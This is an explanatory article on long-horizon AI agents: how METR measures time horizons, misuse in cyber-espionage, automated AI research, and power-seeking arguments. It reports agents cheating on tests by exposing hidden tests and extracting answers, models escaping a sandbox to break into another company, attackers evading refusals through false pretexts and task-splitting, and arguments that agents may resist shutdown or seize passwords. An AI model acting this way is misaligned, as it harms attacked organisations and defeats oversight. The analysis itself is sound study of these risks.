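# Long-horizon AI agents: why their capabilities are considered dangerous and why they are hard to contain

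## What a long-horizon AI agent is and how its reach is measured

A long-horizon AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many dependent steps, over hours or longer, with little human direction. The best-studied ones write software. A programmer describes a bug to fix or a program to build, and the agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again until it reports that it has finished. The strongest public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

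Some researchers regard this general ability as a source of catastrophic risk, separate from any single dangerous skill such as knowing how to make a pathogen. They worry that a system that can get around ordinary obstacles could also get around the people trying to correct or stop it. For years this argument was mostly theoretical, but in 2026 there were some real cases of agents leaving the environments in which developers were testing them.

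Researchers have no settled definition of an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when it pursues more complex goals, works in more complex surroundings, plans and adapts more independently, and takes more actions directly. A chatbot that answers a question about tax law ranks low on all four scales, while a system that spends two days rebuilding a tax program ranks high, even though both may use the same language model.

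### From language model to agent

A language model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to continue the text it is given. On its own, the model can't open a file, send a message or keep information from one session to the next.

A language model becomes an agent when it is connected to a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a text editor, with the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This cycle of acting, observing and revising continues until the model's output indicates that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or text.

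Suppose an online shop gives an agent the ordinary task of moving its invoices from an old database to a new one without changing any amounts. The model first requests lists of files, then uses them to draft an eight-step plan, which it saves as a note. It writes a conversion script, runs it on a copy of the data and then runs the shop's 2,000 tests, of which 40 fail. The error messages point to rounding, because the old database stored whole cents and the new one stores decimals. The model rewrites that part of the script and runs the tests again. This time three fail, all involving invoices issued near midnight at the end of a month, because of a time zone mismatch that the rounding errors had hidden.

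By evening the record of the work is longer than the model can take in at once. The harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary and its saved notes. On the second day it converts the real data, compares totals, finds one customer counted twice and goes back to step three of its plan.

This task is hard because its steps depend on each other, even though no single step is hard. An unnoticed early mistake spoils everything after it, and understanding each repair requires knowing what has already failed.

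### Three meanings of "learning from feedback"

People say of such a system that it learns from feedback, and they may mean any of three processes.

The first happens before the shop sees the model. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that whatever behaviour earned a high score becomes more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. If a trick earned the score, training strengthens the trick, and some researchers think that enough of this training teaches a model to seek the score for its own sake.

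When the agent corrects itself within a task, for example by reading an error message and rewriting its script, the model's weights don't change. The new information is in the text that the harness passes to the model, and it is lost when the task ends and the harness clears that text.

Some harnesses also keep a memory between tasks. At the end of the invoice job, the agent might save a note that the shop's old records store amounts in whole cents, and the harness would load that note at the start of the next job. The weights again stay the same, but the note changes how the agent behaves on later jobs.

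A change to an agent's memory file is easier to inspect and undo than a change to its weights. An operator can open the memory file, read it and delete a line. A habit that reinforcement learning has put into the weights is present in every copy of the model, and nobody can find it by reading the weights.

### Capability, propensity and access

Suppose that late on the second day the agent needs to update a reporting server, but nobody has given it the password. An old settings file in a folder it can read contains an administrator's password.

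Capability is whether the agent can find that password and work out what it opens. Propensity is whether it tends to use the password rather than stop to ask. Access is whether the harness lets it read that folder and the network lets it reach that server.

An agent's ability, tendencies and access can easily change independently. A new model may be more capable than the old one but have the same tendencies. Further training, or one more sentence in the instructions, may shift what the agent tends to do without changing its ability. An administrator can change its access in a minute by moving a file. Tests tend to measure all three together. If the agent does not get into the server, a bare record of its actions may look the same whether it failed to notice the password, noticed it and held back, or tried it and found the network closed.

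### Long-term planning agents

The policy article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) covers a narrower class of system, which it calls the long-term planning agent. It defines this as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

The definition requires a system to produce plans and rank them by their expected effect on a goal far into the future. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, gives a looser description of systems "capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods." That description would cover nearly every agent that can finish a two-day job.

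Cohen's definition would not. The invoice agent did write a plan, but it may well have written the sort of plan that engineers write, because its training data contained thousands of them. Nothing in the harness made it draw up rival plans, forecast what each would do to the shop's invoices over the next five years and pick the winner. Conversely, a stock-ordering program that compares ten-year purchasing plans by expected profit fits the wording rather well, and it couldn't fix a typing error in its own code. (The article's proposals cover only "sufficiently capable" planners, so the ordering program is in no danger.)

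The word "long" also means different things in the two phrases. A time horizon measures a task by how long it would take a skilled person. An agent usually works several times faster than a person, so it may finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. In "long-term planning agent", "long" refers to how far into the future consequences affect the agent's choice of plan. An agent could do an enormous amount of work while choosing its plans only for their effects over the next few days.

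A model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, with only the final result scored, is a hard case in between. The scoring favours early steps that contributed to a good result much later, and it's plausible that enough such training produces a system that ranks plans by their distant effects, though nobody wrote a ranking procedure into it. Whether anyone "designed" it to do so is open to argument under the definition. That is a problem because Cohen and colleagues want the law to forbid building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and reinforcement learning agents are their leading example. A regulator would have to decide which systems fall under the ban, and could not do so from a long time horizon alone.

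### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure of an agent's reach comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an AI system's ability in human working time. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

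Other measures are possible. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents, proposes that regulators look at the sequence of actions an agent takes autonomously. But counting actions can mislead when comparing ability, because agents often write in one go code that a person would build up in many small edits, so a better agent may take fewer steps.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of methods and running results, describes how the group first times people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that one very slow person can't raise much. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR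 marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that it falls along an S-shaped logistic curve when one plots it against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of length counts as one equal step. Write $h$ for the 50% horizon, $t$ for the length of a task and $s$ for the slope per doubling. The chance of success is then

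$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

For each model, METR finds the $h$ and the slope that fit the record of passes and failures best. (Its own formula uses natural logarithms, so its slope is $s$ divided by 0.693.)

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 2-hour task is three halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −(0.6 × 3) = −1.8, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.165), or about 86%. A 64-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the exponent is +1.2, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. At 16 hours the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, which matches the definition of the horizon.

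The formula can also be used to find the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success. For an 80% chance, $s(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.39. Dividing by $s$, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, and 16 hours halved 2.31 times is about 3.2 hours. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete tasks of about three hours only about 80% of the time. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and any flaw in those tasks would shift the estimates.

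A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each 2-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. The human times used for comparison come from hired professionals who are new to each task, and METR thinks that someone who already knew the code would usually be quicker.

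### The results so far

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, a little over four months, with the enlarged collection, compared with 165 days with the original one.

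The current figures come from newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The trend seems more trustworthy than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much more sensitive to such errors. A systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,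 which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

A subtler problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that they are and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the older part of the trend somewhat less impressive, because models were then crossing the easy range. It has little effect on the recent part, because the leading models passed that range in 2025.

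### Few people have done the long tasks

The top end of the scale is poorly supported by data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 collection that would take a person eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), whose title overstates the 27-hour figure, reports that the human times in the November update are again mostly estimates.

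In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that four-fifths of its estimated task lengths fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for the noise might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

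Because of how the curve is fitted, better results can produce a shorter measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. When the March note replaced its actual results on tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record, the horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on those short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over 2 hours.

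For the same model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reviewed her own forecasts. She declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally but concluded that progress was faster than she had predicted in January. That seems the right way to use these figures, because the interval is too wide to rank two leading models, but even its lower end was well above anything from a year earlier. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task collection gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the harder tasks of November were partly meant to address this.

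### Slow and unclear feedback

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks of this kind, because training requires a score for every attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on such tasks. It reports that this training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction.

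The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. However, Faisal reports that METR placed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, too few to estimate a doubling time.

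Models show a similar shortfall on real office work. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, on work that its staff do. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

The commentator Ramez Naam claims the largest gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies to calculate the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. By Faisal's account, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Horizons on METR's scale for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios call for some caution because Naam had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from Epoch's index. Some of the companies'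 internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. But even if the true ratio were a third of his, a horizon of hours on METR's tasks would correspond to well under an hour of a lab's everyday work at the same success rate.

Agents are weakest at work whose success is hard to judge quickly. This offers little reassurance about security, because breaking into a computer is among the easiest work to check. The password either opens the server or doesn't, and METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Much of what people fear agents will do can also be checked quickly.

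### When the agent cheats

The measure also assumes that a pass means the agent did the task. This assumption failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model exposed the hidden tests by putting code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

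METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

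Each row has a weakness, and METR regarded none of the three as a sound measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate an agent's capability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden test suite is also a skill, and a worrying one.

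The problem is that a model's propensity to cheat affects a measure meant to capture its capability. The rate of cheating depends partly on the model and partly, METR believes, on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions, so the same weights could produce a different horizon under different wording. The model also reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, which is a separate reason to doubt how well any test predicts behaviour outside it.

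METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend across earlier models.

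## Why a general skill is treated as a danger in itself

A long time horizon on software tasks can be dangerous because someone with bad intentions, or an agent pursuing the wrong goal, could apply the same persistence to almost any project. The skill may not look dangerous in ordinary use. The agent that moved the shop's invoices needed to know about databases and time zones, and nothing about poisons or missiles.

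Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, made an early version of this argument when AI systems could still do little on their own. They warned that companies were developing systems that plan, act and pursue goals, and that such systems could run in millions of copies. Their reasoning, with some gaps filled in, rests on four premises:

1. A project that could cause a catastrophe takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones.
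2. Those steps need skilled people, who are scarce and who may refuse, talk or get caught.
3. An agent that is good at long tasks in general can do such steps in many fields.
4. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of the agent, cheaply and fast.

If all four hold, a capable agent removes both a shortage and a safeguard, even if its developers never taught it anything hazardous. Tests for specific hazardous skills could then miss the danger.

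An agent that already runs something important could do great damage with a single bad command, without a long project. Bengio and colleagues expected competition to push companies, governments and armies to give agents this kind of control, because those that paid people to check an agent's decisions would fall behind those that didn't. But deliberately attacking a country's power supply or making a new pathogen would be a long project with many chances to fail.

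### Why catching mistakes matters so much

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the project. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%.

In general, if $e$ is the error rate per step, $c$ the share of errors that the agent repairs and $n$ the number of steps, the chance of success is

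$$P = \left(1 - e(1 - c)\right)^n$$

On a 1,000-step project, the agent that never repairs anything succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while the one that repairs nine errors in ten succeeds 37% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore lets an agent take on a project ten times as long with the same odds of success.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, but real errors cluster. An agent that misunderstands one project in a hundred so badly that it gets every step wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other 99, still has 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes 99% of its projects instead of 37%. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which suggests a good deal of clustering.

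Clustering also makes repair harder, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can keep the agent from noticing it. If an agent wrongly believes that the old database stored whole dollars, it will probably write a test that assumes the same thing, and the test will pass. The figure of nine in ten is therefore the least certain part of the calculation, and it must vary a lot between fields. An agent that tries a wrong password finds out in a second and can try another, but a laboratory may lose weeks to a failed cell culture, and an intruder who sets off an alarm can't undo it.

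In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among leading systems' weaknesses. Models probably could not have reached their present time horizons without getting much better at this.

### Deliberate misuse

The clearest test of the premises about people and copies is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's ordinary programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful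 break-ins.

The operators chose a target, and their software divided the attack into small jobs for many copies of the agent. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords to see which systems they gave access to. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting it by intelligence value, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

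Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People still decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and what data to take. Most of the tools were open-source security programs, and the group's development work went mainly into connecting them to the agent. So a general programming agent did most of a job that would otherwise have needed a team of experienced hackers.

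The operation also tested whether anything takes the place of human conscience when agents do the work instead of people. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators got past this by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and by giving each copy a job that looked innocent by itself. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company banned the accounts it found over the next ten days. That safeguard exists only while attackers use a model on the developer's computers, and is lost when they run an open-weight model on their own.

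The agent was also an unreliable hacker. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. It caught too few of its own errors, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic's account is limited as evidence, because the company sold the agent and the account covers only the use of its own models.

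In late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks of this sort (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking software that security teams use to test their own defences and running it with cheap open models, or with commercial models bought through illegal resellers. The NCSC said this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

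This last finding, that the agents invented nothing, is compatible with the generality argument, because that argument is about the kind of cheap labour the NCSC describes. A weakness that wasn't worth an expert's time may be worth pursuing with an agent. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had said something similar three weeks earlier. In a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne blamed the danger on old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit at enormous scale, not on new kinds of attack.

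So far, the evidence shows many more attacks of a familiar size, but not that agents can carry out a catastrophic one, and the NCSC's wording gives no reason to think they already have. The agency's tone is hardening, though. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published in December 2026, describes progress in the leading models as changing the risk for all organisations.

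### Unintended action by the agent

An agent can also cause harm without a criminal directing it. In the middle of a task like the invoice job, a refused login and a failed test can look much alike to the agent, because both mean that its last attempt didn't work. Training that scores only the finished job will strengthen whatever behavior gets past either one. This is why the skill of recovering from errors is hard to separate from the skill of getting around restrictions.

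Whether an agent causes harm depends on both what it can do and what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that a model can be dangerous when it obeys a malicious user, and that disobedience isn't always dangerous. The risks combine when a capable agent does something its operators didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a security test had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they got information that helped them cheat. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would not have been able to escape.

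For an accident like cheating on a test to become a catastrophe, an agent would probably have to keep working against people after they noticed and tried to stop it. A long time horizon would make the agent better at this, but wouldn't by itself give it a reason to do so.

### Automated AI research

Much AI research consists of long software tasks, such as programming an experiment, running it and working out why it failed. Agents that are good at such tasks can therefore help build better agents. This is an indirect danger, because people who would misuse stronger models and companies that can't yet control them both get them sooner, and everyone has less time to prepare.

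The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees over eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had made as much progress on benchmarks in twelve months as in the previous two years. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade.

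METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is very uncertain. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later jump look too big. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also used other evidence in its overall judgment, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

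Employees report a much bigger effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In an earlier METR survey (METR, 2026), AI users reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. These figures are compatible, because an experiment that takes an hour to program instead of two days may still have to wait for a computer to run on and may still produce nothing useful.

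METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that labs also need computing power for their experiments, and that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power for experiments:

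$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

If agents double the labour and the company doubles its computing power to match, progress doubles. Doubling the labour alone would raise progress by a factor of only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so the extra labour accounts for a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli also estimates AI's share at below half. One could credit AI with the extra machines too, if the company bought them because its agents had more experiments to run. The disagreement matters for policy because, if progress depends this heavily on computing power, a government could slow it by limiting the machines available for experiments.

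Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the public now has to trust METR on a very important number. Anthropic's own account had been less reliable. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document, according to Brinsa, called a factor of more than 2 plausible. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, but agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)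 that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

A one-time doubling would be much less worrying than one that leads to further acceleration. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the rate could keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year, assuming nothing else gets in the way. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Tadepalli, however, computing power for experiments would soon become one. People still do the most important parts of the work. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own, though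 Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

### The case that capability isn't power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that a general skill implies a general danger. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. On their view, an agent can become much more capable without becoming more powerful if people limit what it can reach and check what it does. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and want proof of reliability before they trust a machine with anything important. This would give developers, firms and governments time to learn from small failures.

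Physical bottlenecks are the best support for this view. CSIS compares a harmful project to climbing a ladder on which AI can add some missing rungs but not others. In one biology study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did multistage laboratory work found no significant benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. In 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. This required expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium and specialised facilities, which planning skill can't supply.

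These results weaken the claim that a general agent can supply the steps in every field. An agent that can plan an experiment is of little use to someone without a laboratory, but is more useful to a state or company that already has one, where expert labour may be what is missing. The trial also tested models that predate most of the recent growth in time horizons, so it may be weak evidence about current ones. Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI system might acquire money and enlist people to help it. An agent could then get the remaining physical steps done without a body, although the people it enlisted might refuse or report it, which would restore some of the check that human involvement provides.

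The distinction between capability and power is weakest in computing. The targets of the 2025 spying campaign had not given the attackers' agents any access. The agents gained it through their own capability, by finding weaknesses and using stolen passwords. People can limit what an agent is allowed to reach, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the limit holds only if the agent can't break it. Slow adoption doesn't help much either, because criminals don't wait for proof that agents are reliable, and a lab can use its own agents for research immediately.

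### Defence, and restricting knowledge instead

The same skills help defenders. CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. The developers of Linux, the operating system most servers run, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, which the NCSC's chief cited as a sign of how much faster the work now goes. Restricting capable agents too tightly could leave defenders without them while attackers use open models.

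Whether this favours defenders depends on how quickly they act. An attacker can use a newly found weakness immediately, but a patch protects only the organisations that install it. The attacks the NCSC described in November used known weaknesses, so better tools for finding flaws wouldn't have stopped them. The problem is worse in biology, because protection against a new virus can't be downloaded like a software patch.

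Another response is to restrict hazardous knowledge and leave the general skill alone. A developer could keep papers on making viruses more dangerous out of a model's training data, and firms that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. A programming agent would lose almost nothing from either measure, but restricting the general skill would remove what makes agents useful for ordinary work, such as handling a shop's invoices.

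This argument is strong in biology, where turning a plan into a weapon depends on a few pieces of knowledge and a few suppliers. (The US government's updated framework for screening DNA orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.) It is much weaker for computer attacks. The 2025 campaign relied overwhelmingly on public tools, and attackers need largely the same knowledge to break into a server that administrators need to protect it. Missing knowledge also matters less to an agent that can search for it, test what it finds and correct its mistakes. Even if a developer removed every text on breaking into databases, the agent could still read a database's manual and experiment until it found a way in.

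## Why long-term goals may lead an agent to seek power

If an agent starts doing something harmful, the obvious remedy is to switch it off. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable agent would try to prevent this. Their argument assumes only that the agent has a goal and can work out that it will achieve less of that goal once it is off, so it applies even to an agent that doesn't fear death or dislike people.

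The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro expected systems with very different goals to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many different agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In this literature, "seeks" and "prefers" usually mean only that an agent reliably picks actions that lead to something.

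Suppose the invoice agent's goal is to keep the shop's invoices accurate. An administrator's password and more computing power would help. So would staying in operation, because the agent can't correct an invoice while it is off. Mostly the same things would help if its goal were to win at chess or find a malaria drug.

An agent may not take an action even if it would help with one of its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Taking the password could help with the invoices and still be a bad choice overall. Thorstad adds that the thesis supports fears of an existential catastrophe only if agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause one, and such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Whether an agent would seek power or resist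 shutdown therefore depends a good deal on which goals it has and how much weight it gives each one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument into six premises. Its author, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best people at work that brings real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people and the world would affect those plans.

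| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
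| Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The premises about feasibility and incentives look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2022. Setting both to 100% would raise the product to only about 10%, so most of the remaining disagreement must be about whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

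Carlsmith thinks harmless systems may be hard to build mainly because of instrumental convergence. If a designer gets an agent's goals slightly wrong, power will usually help the agent achieve those goals too. The designer therefore has to get the goals right or make sure the agent doesn't pursue its goals by gaining power.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent that seeks power usually gives up time or takes a risk now to be better placed later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Researchers usually express this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps ahead counts γ² times as much, and so on.

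Suppose a resource costs 1 now and returns 0.1 at every later step. The returns are worth

$$0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + 0.1\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{0.1\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Acquiring the resource is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.91. At γ = 0.5 the agent gets back a tenth of what it gave up, and at γ = 0.99 it gets back almost ten times what it gave up. The threshold is the same for any final goal that the resource serves at this rate.

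A threshold of 0.91 isn't very demanding. At that value, a reward seven steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one, and an agent on a two-day job may take thousands of steps. Even an agent that ignores everything after its current task ends could therefore benefit from collecting passwords early in the job.

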